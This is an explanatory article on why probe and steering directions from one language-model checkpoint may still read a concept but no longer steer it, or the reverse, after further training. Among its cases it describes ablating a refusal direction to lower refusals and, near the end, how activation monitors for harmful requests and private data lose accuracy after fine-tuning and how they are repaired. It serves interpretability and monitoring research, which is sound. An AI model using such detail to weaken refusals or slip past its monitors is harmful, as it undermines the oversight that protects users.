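# Why a concept direction can still be read but no longer steered, or the reverse, after a language model is trained further

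## Directions, probes, steering and checkpoints

A language model represents the text it has processed as long vectors of numbers, called hidden states, and computes each next word from them. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of these vectors. For example, hidden states from true statements tend to lie further along one direction than those from false statements. Researchers have found similar directions for sentiment, refusal of harmful requests, and character traits such as sycophancy. They can use such a direction for reading, which means predicting from a hidden state whether the concept is present, or for writing, which means changing the model's output by adding the direction to the hidden state or removing it.

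Developers keep training their models and save the weights at intervals; each saved copy is a checkpoint. A direction taken from one checkpoint may still read the concept in a later one but no longer steer the model, or the reverse. This matters to anyone who screens a model's hidden states for, say, private data and needs to know whether the detector still works after an update. It also matters for theory, because it is not obvious whether successful reading or successful steering with an old direction, if either, would justify concluding that the model still handles the concept in the old way.

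### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has one vector, to which every layer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes a result from it, and adds that result to the stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it. The hidden state h after a given layer is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all layers up to that point. In models of ordinary size, h has several thousand entries.

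The additive structure makes steering possible. When an experimenter adds a vector after layer 14, every later layer receives it in the same way as layer 14's own output. Those later layers, together with the final step that turns the last hidden state into word probabilities, make up the model's readout. A probe, by contrast, is an external classifier that a researcher trains, and it plays no part in the model's computation.

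### Reading and writing with one vector

A linear probe consists of a vector w and a threshold. Its score for a hidden state is the dot product w·h, and it predicts that the concept is present when the score exceeds the threshold. The simplest way to obtain a direction is the mean difference:

v = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, averaged the hidden states at the last token of prompts about true statements and of prompts about false ones, then used the difference between the two averages as both a probe and a steering vector. Other probes, such as logistic regression, also account for how widely the states vary within each class, so they usually give a different direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found in three models that the direction that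 best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that steered best.

A common measure of how well a direction can be read is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. If further training shifts all hidden states by the same amount, an old probe's accuracy at its original threshold can therefore fall sharply while its AUROC stays the same.

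A direction v can be used to change a hidden state h in two ways. Steering by addition replaces h with h + a·v, where the size of a sets the strength of the push and its sign sets whether the push is toward or away from the concept. Directional ablation removes the state's component along v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the probe score is 3, steering with a = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Du and colleagues add a refusal direction only at the layer where they found it, but ablate it at every layer and token position, which is sensible because a later layer could otherwise restore the component.

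Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether the behaviour depends on it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports both tests and a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probe used the residual stream before the model had generated anything, and predicted which of two kinds of response would follow with an accuracy of 0.87. Adding the direction raised the behaviour from 0% to 86% of responses, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. A single direction can therefore pass all three tests within one checkpoint, but these results don't show whether it would still pass them after more training.

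### Why a direction can be copied between checkpoints

Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete sequence for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, teaches the model to predict text. Midtraining continues on 100 billion tokens that favour mathematics, code and question answering, and a further stage extends the length of text the model can handle. Post-training consists, in order, of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), largely on tasks where a program can check the result. The institute also released the intermediate checkpoints, which is why so much research on this subject uses its models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer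 open model with checkpoints from the same stages.

Each stage starts from the final weights of the previous one. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a run of the later stages on OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the preceding generation. The learning rate, which scales the size of each update to the weights, starts at about 7 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, then drops to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RL. The RL rate is lower than the midtraining rate by a factor of about 150. How far the weights move in total also depends on the number of updates, but the low rates make it plausible that the late stages adjust an existing arrangement of the residual stream and leave most of it in place. Lineages can also branch. Some Olmo 3 models go straight from the base model to RL, while others start from the same base model but go through SFT first.

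Two models trained from separate random starts have no such common origin. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, along with every matrix the layers use to read from it and write to it, the model would behave exactly as before. The direction for a concept would then be different. Because every such rotation gives the same behaviour, a vector from one model is, in principle, meaningless in the other.

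Actual models depart slightly from this picture. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard algorithm for updating weights. But this helps very little in matching coordinates between models, judging by the results of de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched the coordinates of one small model, Pythia-160M, with the most similar coordinates of other models, and found an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. A second Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed gave 0.30, with a similarly small drop under rotation. Because the procedure could pair any coordinate with any other, even this small difference does not mean that the two models represent the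 same thing in the same-numbered coordinate.

To move a direction between unrelated models, researchers first fit a map between the models' hidden states. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two image models with the same design but different training data. The models' hidden states for the same images hardly matched coordinate by coordinate until a fitted rotation aligned them. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used a fitted linear map to move probes and steering vectors between language models of different sizes. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of map to steer large models with vectors from small ones.

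Steering vectors and probes transfer from model A to model B by different rules. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the map from A to B. A probe scores states, so B's state has to be mapped back to A and scored there, which is equivalent to multiplying the probe by the transpose of the map from B to A. Sadeghi and Becker use both rules. They add that some of the loss in steering may come from their maps, which fitted the concept texts worse than the neutral text used to estimate them.

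Within one lineage, the natural map is the identity, so both rules reduce to copying the vector. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They took directions for traits such as sycophancy from pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 and added them, unmapped, to its post-trained descendants. Copying avoids errors from a fitted map, but it assumes that training has not gradually rotated the coordinates. If it has, a copied direction can fail even if the computation around it is unchanged.

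### Measuring how much survives

A moved direction is one that researchers find in one checkpoint and apply unchanged in another. A native direction is one they find and apply in the same checkpoint. Probes are usually called frozen or refitted instead. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) fit a frozen probe once and reuse it, and train a refitted probe anew at each checkpoint. Comparing the two is necessary because a frozen probe can fail for at least two reasons. The hidden states may no longer distinguish the concept, or they may distinguish it along a different direction. A refitted probe will succeed only in the second case.

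The native direction also supplies the yardstick. Sadeghi and Becker defined a pair of ratios for transfer between models, and the same ratios serve for checkpoints:

reading retention = (AUROC moved − 0.5) / (AUROC native − 0.5)

writing retention = effect moved / effect native

Subtracting 0.5 makes a moved probe at chance score 0. A negative value means the old direction now ranks the examples backwards. For writing, the effect is the change from the unsteered model, so a direction that changes nothing also scores 0.

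Suppose a native probe reaches an AUROC of 0.96 and the moved one 0.88. Reading retention is then 0.38 / 0.46, or 83%. For writing, we can use measurements from Du and colleagues, who added the refusal direction of the base model Llama 3.1 8B to the hidden states of two of its descendants while these answered 100 harmless prompts. In an SFT model, the share of refusals rose from 0.01 to 0.85 with the base model's direction and to 1.0 with the native one, so writing retention is 0.84 / 0.99, or 85%. In Meta's own Instruct model, the share rose from zero to 0.08 with the base model's direction and to 1.0 with the native one, so writing retention is 8%.

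The steering operation, addition or ablation, can matter as much as the checkpoint, so a figure for how much steering effect a direction retains means little unless the operation is reported with it. When Du and colleagues ablated directions in the SFT model on harmful prompts, the model's native direction lowered refusals from 0.99 to 0.79, while the base model's direction left them at 0.99. In this checkpoint, the base model's direction thus retains 85% of the native effect by addition and none by ablation, although the ablation result rests on a native effect of only 20 points.

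Steering strength must also be made comparable across checkpoints. Hidden states change in length over training, so a push that is large in one checkpoint may be slight in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale every push to the average length of the hidden states in the steered model. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at the strengths where they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

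Reading retention can overstate how well an old probe still works, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and, near that ceiling, a large loss of separation lowers it by only a few hundredths. The measure d′ has no ceiling. It equals √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For two normally distributed groups of scores with equal spread, d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. In the example above, d′ falls from 2.48 to 1.66, so the moved probe keeps 67% of the separation, compared with 83% on the AUROC scale. Sadeghi and Becker saw the same shrinkage in their own results, from 81–91% on the AUROC scale to 65–79% on the d′ scale. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a small gap between the reading and writing ratios, because the two measure different quantities.

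### Four possible outcomes

With a retention for each use, a direction that somebody moves to a later checkpoint can end up in one of four places.

| Outcome | Reading retention | Writing retention | What a single test would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | high | high | Either test suggests that the direction persisted |
| Only reading survives | high | low | A probe suggests persistence, steering suggests loss |
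| Only writing survives | low | high | A probe suggests loss, steering suggests persistence |
| Neither survives | low | low | Either test suggests loss, even if a refitted probe would find the concept along a new direction |

The boundary between high and low is a convention. Sadeghi and Becker set the threshold for strong sharing at 0.8, counted sharing below 0.5 as weak, and described both numbers as round values. Nine of their twelve comparisons between models were inconclusive, mostly because writing retention fell between the two thresholds.

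A mechanism here means the computation by which earlier layers produce a signal for the concept and later layers turn that signal into behaviour. Neither the first row nor the last is enough to establish whether the mechanism persisted. In the first row, the probe may be reading information that the model never uses, and the push may work through a route that the model's own activity never takes. In the last row, training may have only rotated the computation, which would leave both copies of the old direction useless.

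## Why reading and writing depend on different parts of the network

A probe reads a hidden state, so it depends only on the earlier layers that produce that state. Steering changes the hidden state, so its effect depends mainly on the later layers, which turn it into an output. Further training updates all the layers, but it can change how the earlier ones represent a concept without much affecting how the later ones respond to it, or the reverse. A direction can therefore keep working for one use after it stops working for the other.

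### The gradient argument

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) divides an image classifier at a chosen layer into a feature extractor, which turns the input into a hidden state, and a head, which turns the hidden state into a prediction. A language model can be divided in the same way. Let h(x) be the hidden state that the early layers produce from a text x, and let F(h) be a number that the later layers compute from it, such as the log-odds that the model refuses a request.

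A probe's score is w·h(x), which does not involve F. For a fixed set of texts, the probe's AUROC depends only on the distributions of hidden states for texts with and without the concept. If you replaced the weights of all the later layers with random ones, the probe's performance would not change. The exception is a probe run on text the model wrote, because the later layers influence that text.

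For steering, a small push a·v changes the output by approximately

F(h + a·v) − F(h) ≈ a (g·v)

Here g is the gradient of F at h, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each coordinate of the hidden state. The effect per unit of strength is therefore g·v. Pahde and colleagues use the same product to measure how sensitive a classifier is to a concept. Among vectors of equal length, the one that points along g has the largest effect, as *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) notes for a transformer that models particle collisions.

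The separation is exact for reading but only approximate for writing. Because g is the gradient at a particular hidden state, F may respond differently after training moves the hidden states, even if no later layer has changed.

Writing retention is roughly (g·v_old) / (g·v_native), where g is the later checkpoint's gradient averaged over the test inputs. The ratio doesn't include the earlier checkpoint's gradient, so a low value means only that the later checkpoint responds less to the old direction than to its own. This can happen because the later layers changed, or because the early layers now represent the concept along a direction that has a larger effect.

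Ablating v depends on both the earlier and the later layers. To first order, removing (h·v)v changes the output by −(h·v)(g·v), which is minus the probe score times the steering effect. For ablation to remove a concept's influence on the output, the activation must still vary along v with the concept, and the later layers must still respond to v. Adding v requires only that the later layers respond to it.

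### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the hidden state in checkpoint A has two coordinates, h = (y + e1, e2). The label y is +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and e1 and e2 are independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The output is g·h with g = (1, 0), so it equals the first coordinate. The difference between the mean hidden states with and without the concept points along v = (1, 0). When v is used as a probe, the mean scores with and without the concept are 2 standard deviations apart, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92. When v is used as a steering vector, it raises the output by g·v = 1 per unit of strength.

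The table shows this checkpoint and three ways further training might change it. The old direction is (1, 0) throughout, and the native direction is each checkpoint's mean difference, scaled to length 1.

| Checkpoint | h | g | Old direction: AUROC, effect | Native direction: AUROC, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (y + e1, e2) | (1, 0) | 0.92, 1 | 0.92, 1 |
| Case 1: only the readout changes | (y + e1, e2) | (0, 1) | 0.92, 0 | 0.92, 0 |
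| Case 2: the concept moves and the readout widens | (e1, y + e2) | (1, 1) | 0.50, 1 | 0.92, 1 |
| Case 3: the concept gains a copy, which the readout now uses | (y + e1, y + e2) | (0, 1) | 0.92, 0 | 0.98, 0.71 |

In case 1, the early layers are unchanged, so the old probe works as well as before, and any comparison of hidden states, including CKA, would show no difference between the two checkpoints. But the later layers now respond only to the second coordinate, so the old steering vector has no effect. The native direction is still (1, 0), so it has no effect either, and writing retention is 0/0, which is undefined. Someone who tested only the old direction might conclude that it needed refitting, but this output no longer depends on the concept.

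In case 2, the early layers have moved the concept to the second coordinate. The first now holds only noise, so the old probe falls to chance and reading retention is 0%. The later layers add the two coordinates, so a push along the first still raises the output by 1 and writing retention is 100%. Ablation would show that the concept no longer uses the first coordinate, because removing that coordinate leaves an output of y + e2, which still follows the concept. In checkpoint A, the same ablation would leave an output of zero. Du and colleagues' SFT model would fit this arrangement, because the base model's refusal direction worked in it by addition but not by ablation. However, their native direction had too small an ablation effect to settle the matter.

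Case 3 has the opposite mismatch, and its native direction does steer. The concept now appears in both coordinates, but the readout has switched to the new one. The old direction therefore keeps 88% of the native direction's reading performance but none of its steering effect. A probe would not reveal that the old vector can no longer be used to control the model.

### Large pushes and uneven gradients

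In a real network, the gradient changes as the push moves the hidden state. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) points out that the terms left out of the first-order formula grow with the square of the push, so the formula is reliable only for small pushes. To estimate how much each component of a model contributes to steered refusals, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) averages the gradient over several points between the original and the steered hidden state. For a smooth F, the average of g·v over the whole path, times a, gives the exact change in output. These gradients still come from the later layers.

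The gradient also varies between inputs, so the same push may work on one prompt and have the opposite effect on another. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, link this to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the push changes. They took mean-difference vectors for four behaviours in three models of 7–8 billion parameters and isolated the part of each vector along the 15 directions of greatest curvature. This part typically made up 1–5% of the vector's squared length. Steering with it alone moved between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, behaviour and layer. The lowest figure is barely worse than chance, but for refusal in Llama 3.1 8B the figure was 100% at every layer they tested.

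Removing this part barely changed the vectors (their cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.97), but it improved steering in all 25 conditions where the team scored generated text. So two nearly parallel vectors can steer noticeably differently. The curvature depends mostly on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every coordinate of the hidden state. Like g, the Jacobian describes the later layers, so if training changes them, a small part of an old vector that used to be harmless could start to do damage.

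### Filters and patterns

The best probe and the best steering vector usually differ even within a single checkpoint, although the two-dimensional example used one direction for both. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain the statistical reason in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. For example, if one sensor on a patient's head picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal. This subtraction is a probe with weights (1, −1), so the second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

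Haufe and colleagues use "filter" for a vector that extracts a signal from the data and "pattern" for a vector that describes where the signal appears in the data. The pattern here is (1, 0). Because a filter has to cancel the noise as well as amplify the signal, it generally points in a different direction from the pattern.

In their main numerical example, the two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two coordinates is negatively correlated. The mean difference Δμ lies along (1, 0). The best linear classifier is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how examples of the same class vary. It points along (1, 2). Its scores correlate with the class label at 0.92, versus 0.83 for the mean difference, even though the second coordinate carries no information about the class on its own. Multiplying a filter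 by the covariance of all the data, both classes together, gives its pattern. For the filter (1, 2), the pattern is a multiple of (1, 0).

For hidden states, the mean difference is the pattern, and probes such as logistic regression are filters. Pahde and colleagues tested this distinction on image classifiers, using concepts they could insert themselves, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion. They took the true concept direction from the difference between the hidden states of the same picture with and without the timestamp. Across the convolutional layers of one network and all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than a trained linear classifier's direction was, although the classifier separated the two classes better.

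Only an experiment on the model can show whether the pattern or the filter steers better, because that depends on g, which the data alone don't determine. The pattern seems the natural choice because it reproduces the change that the concept makes. If the later layers respond to (1, 0), a filter along (1, 2) has only 45% of the effect of a pattern of the same length, because part of the filter's length lies along coordinates that only cancel noise. But if the later layers were an ideal classifier, g would point along the filter, and the pattern would have only 45% of the filter's effect.

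The distinction also affects how well an old probe works after further training. Suppose that in this example training leaves both class means alone but reverses the sign of the noise correlation. The mean difference, which was the worse probe before training, still reads the concept with an AUROC of 0.98. The old filter's AUROC falls from nearly 1 to 0.90, because the filter now adds up noise that it used to cancel. A frozen logistic probe can therefore deteriorate even when the class means have not changed.

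### Where reading and steering work best within one model

Sadeghi and Becker measured how far apart the two optima lie in three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Earlier comparisons had set one trained probe against the mean difference. They instead built a continuous family of directions between the two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

I is the identity matrix. The λI term is needed because a hidden state has thousands of coordinates, more than there are examples, so Σ alone has no inverse. The direction corrects strongly for noise when λ is small and approaches the mean difference as λ grows. λ is expressed in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate.

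Each direction served as both a probe and a steering vector for two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the best false one on the TruthfulQA question set. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after part of a Yelp restaurant or shop review.

The directions were compared at strengths that produced an equal side effect on unrelated text. This side effect was measured on 200 neutral sentences as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the model's next-word predictions with and without the push. For small pushes, the side effect grows with the square of the strength, so the comparison effectively ranks directions by g·v divided by the square root of the side effect at unit strength. Both g·v and the side effect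 depend on the later layers.

Reading worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ = 10τ or higher. Across ten depths, the best λ was higher for steering than for reading in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all.

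The loss of steering effect from using the wrong direction varied by concept. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and some intermediate directions did 27–56% better. When the probe and the steering test used the same texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. There is thus strong evidence that the best probing and steering directions differ in these models, but the position of the best steering direction within the family varies.

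A simple first-order prediction assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference affects the behaviour, and adjusts for how strongly the model can be pushed along each direction within the side-effect limit. Its correlation with the measured steering curves was between 0.91 and 1.00. This suggests that, for these directions, the later layers respond more as if g pointed along the pattern than along the filter, and therefore that the model's own readout of a concept differs from the best probe. However, the prediction was too low for Gemma and missed some of the extra effect of intermediate directions on sentiment.

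Gemma's mean-difference vector steers both truthfulness and sentiment, even though it reads them poorly, with AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the vector that carries no information about the concept and has no effect on the behaviour. Such a component adds noise to a probe's scores, but in steering it mostly just takes up part of the vector's length.

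Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found a related gap with vectors that make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's antonym. Nadaf tested reading with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to an earlier hidden state, to see whether that state already contains the right answer. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens could not find the answer at any layer. The reverse occurred in three. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten, so some of the gap reflects the limits of the lens. Timing may explain more of it. The vectors worked best at layers 2–8, whereas the lens could read answers only at layers 28–32, as expected if steering at an early layer starts a computation that produces the answer only later. The lens also tests for the answer, while the vector encodes the task, so the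 comparison is looser than one between a probe and a steering vector for the same concept.

The opposite gap also occurs. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on tool-using agents in which a probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 but the model still failed to act. Because such gaps exist within a single checkpoint, good reading and poor steering in a later checkpoint do not by themselves show that further training caused the gap. The native direction may have the same gap, so both retention ratios divide by its performance.

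### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A probe and a steering vector also behave differently under a change of coordinates. If the matrix M maps model A's hidden states to model B's, and N maps B's back to A's, the two transfer rules given earlier are:

steering vector: v → Mv

probe: w → Nᵀw

Both rules give the same vector for a pure rotation but different vectors for a stretch. If B's first coordinate is ten times as large as A's and the second is unchanged, the vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1) for steering and (0.1, 1) for reading. If further training stretched a single model's hidden states, a vector copied from before training would be wrong for both uses and would need a different correction for each.

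Chen and colleagues used these rules for model stitching, in which a fitted map feeds the output of one model's early layers into another model's later layers. They trained maps in both directions together, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. When they used a map to transfer a probe from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one, the probe was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model.

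The steering tests used a different pair of models, Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and vectors that make the model answer in another language. When moved from the larger model to the smaller, the German vector produced German in 79% of responses, compared with 81% for the smaller model's native vector, but the Hungarian vector succeeded in only 6%, compared with 72%. When moved from the smaller model to the larger, the French vector succeeded in 69% of responses, while the larger model's native vector succeeded in 9%. Writing retention can therefore exceed 100%, because a native mean difference may steer poorly. The probes and steering vectors were moved between different pairs of models, so these results can't show which transfers better.

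Sadeghi and Becker made that comparison directly. For reading, they used a direction from near the probe end of the family, and for writing, they used the mean difference. They moved both directions between the same three models, covering all six ordered pairs, and fitted each map on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. The table gives the retention of each direction.

| From → to | Truthfulness: reading | Truthfulness: writing | Sentiment: reading | Sentiment: writing |
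|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Probes, which read a concept, kept 81–91% of their native performance, while steering vectors, which write it, kept 44–93%. Steering vectors kept less than probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons; the exception was sentiment from Llama to Qwen. For a third concept, whether the model will fail to answer a question correctly, steering vectors kept less in all six pairs, with 30–79% compared with 89–96% for probes.

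Nine of the 12 comparisons were still inconclusive by the preset thresholds. One counted as shared for reading only (truthfulness from Llama to Gemma) and two as shared for both uses (sentiment from Llama and from Gemma to Qwen). On the d′ scale, reading retention was higher in nine comparisons instead of 11. The comparisons are also not independent, since each model takes part in eight of the 12. The tendency is consistent in these three models, but that is too little evidence to treat it as a general law.

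Retention was low when directions were moved by the wrong rule. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering rule had reading retention between −10% and 17%. Gemma's mean differences had writing retention between −13% and 7% when moved to the other two models by the probe rule, compared with 62–81% by the steering rule.

A vector moved from another model could also steer Gemma without resembling Gemma's own. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. This is consistent with the gradient argument, because two vectors can have the same product with g and point in different directions. Here, most of the length of Gemma's own vector lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment.

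These results come from three models of different families, not from checkpoints of one model, and a fitted map connects each pair. Some of the loss in steering may come from these maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance in hidden states on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

Researchers could join the early layers of one checkpoint to the later layers of another checkpoint of the same model, without fitting a map between them, to help locate a steering failure. If an old steering vector no longer works in the new checkpoint, they could test it with the new early layers feeding the old later layers. If the vector works there, the change in the later layers is responsible for the failure. If it still fails, the hidden states have probably moved to a region where even the old layers respond to the vector differently.

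## When a probe from an earlier checkpoint still reads the concept

A frozen probe is a fixed vector with a fixed threshold, so if its performance on the same texts changes, the hidden states must have changed. If its accuracy drops, further training may have removed the information, moved it to another direction, or only shifted the scores across the old threshold. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, and each needs a different remedy.

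### Three ways a frozen probe can fail

Two checks tell these cases apart: the frozen probe's AUROC and the performance of a refitted probe.

| What training did | Frozen probe: AUROC | Frozen probe: accuracy at the old threshold | Refitted probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the information | falls | falls | fails | none at this layer |
| Rotated the encoding | falls | falls | works | refit the probe |
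| Shifted the scores | holds | falls | works | move the threshold |

Suppose a probe's scores average +1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 0. With equally many texts of each kind, accuracy is 84% and AUROC is 0.92. If training adds the same vector δ to every hidden state, every score changes by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector. If that change is +2, the averages become +3 and +1. The probe now flags almost every text with the concept but also 84% of the texts without it, so accuracy falls to 58%. AUROC is still 0.92, and moving the threshold to 2 brings accuracy back to 84%.

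Real cases can mix all three. A change in the noise, like the reversed correlation in the earlier example of filters and patterns, produces the same symptoms as a rotation. Even when a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no linear probe can read.

### Large rotations can cost little

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) derives how much separation a frozen probe keeps when the difference between the class means rotates away from the probe's direction. If the noise is equally large in every direction, a rotation by an angle θ leaves the frozen probe with cos θ times the separation d′ that a native probe would capture. A 30° rotation leaves 87%. If the native d′ is 2, as in the example above, the native probe's AUROC is 0.92, while the frozen probe's is 0.89 after a 30° rotation and still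 0.76 after a 60° rotation.

The class difference can rotate without reducing the absolute separation that an old probe measures. If the difference changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), it has turned by 30°, but a probe along (1, 0) still separates the classes by 2. The new component only adds separation that a refitted probe could use.

Tsatsos tested this on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each base model, then applied it unchanged to two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model R1. The test prompts came from XSTest, a set in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, such as "kill" in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

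Further training rotated the class difference by 17° to 35°, but the frozen probe's AUROC, which started at 0.88–0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC. In the four reasoning models, the frozen probe kept 88–98% of the native separation, more than the 82–86% predicted by the cosine rule. In all eight successors, a refitted probe did slightly better than the original probe had on the base model, as one would expect if training had added to the class difference.

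The old threshold did less well on a second set of prompts, which sound harmful but are benign. The probes wrongly flagged 29–42% of them in the base models and 38–68% in the reasoning models. AUROC for telling these prompts from harmful ones changed by no more than 0.042 in any of the four cases, so the increase looks like a shift in the probes' scores, which an auditor who checked only AUROC would have missed.

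Some probes also keep working through much of pretraining. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, used the hidden states of Olmo 3 7B to predict whether the model would answer benchmark questions correctly. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 at the final checkpoint. But this probe is a small neural network that combines the hidden states of all layers. Linear probes trained and tested at step 800,000 averaged only 0.58, so we can infer little from this result about whether any single direction survives.

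The same study shows that a probe can rank cases nearly as well as before even when its absolute predictions become much less accurate. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000, then applied a probe trained on the undamaged checkpoint. The model's success rate fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.76.

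### Monitors that go stale after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning breaks many frozen probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested activation monitors, which are probes that screen a deployed model's hidden states. The four monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan trained them as logistic probes at six layers of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then froze them and measured their AUROC again after each of 12 updates.

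Some of these updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small matrices and adds them to the existing weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same with a quantized model. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and random seed. A large drop means AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Combinations | Large drop | AUROC below 0.70 |
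|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The type of monitor mattered almost as much as the type of update. Large drops occurred in 57% of the combinations for private data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. The refusal monitor used XSTest, the same prompts on which Tsatsos found little loss, so the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The distinction tested by these prompts survives training well, but it would be risky to expect the same of a monitor for private data.

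Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove private data from text, which may partly explain why that monitor was fragile. But the refusal monitor stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily break the probe for it.

A uniform score shift can't explain the large drops in Duan's results, because it cannot lower AUROC. The information was also still present, at least in the 42 combinations where Duan retrained the probes, since retraining recovered a median of 98% of the drop. The remaining explanations are a rotation or a change in the noise.

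One can often keep the old probe by correcting the hidden states. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applied the frozen probe to the mapped states. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The criterion for repair was lenient (recovering half of the lost AUROC, or reaching 0.70), but the monitor for private data returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

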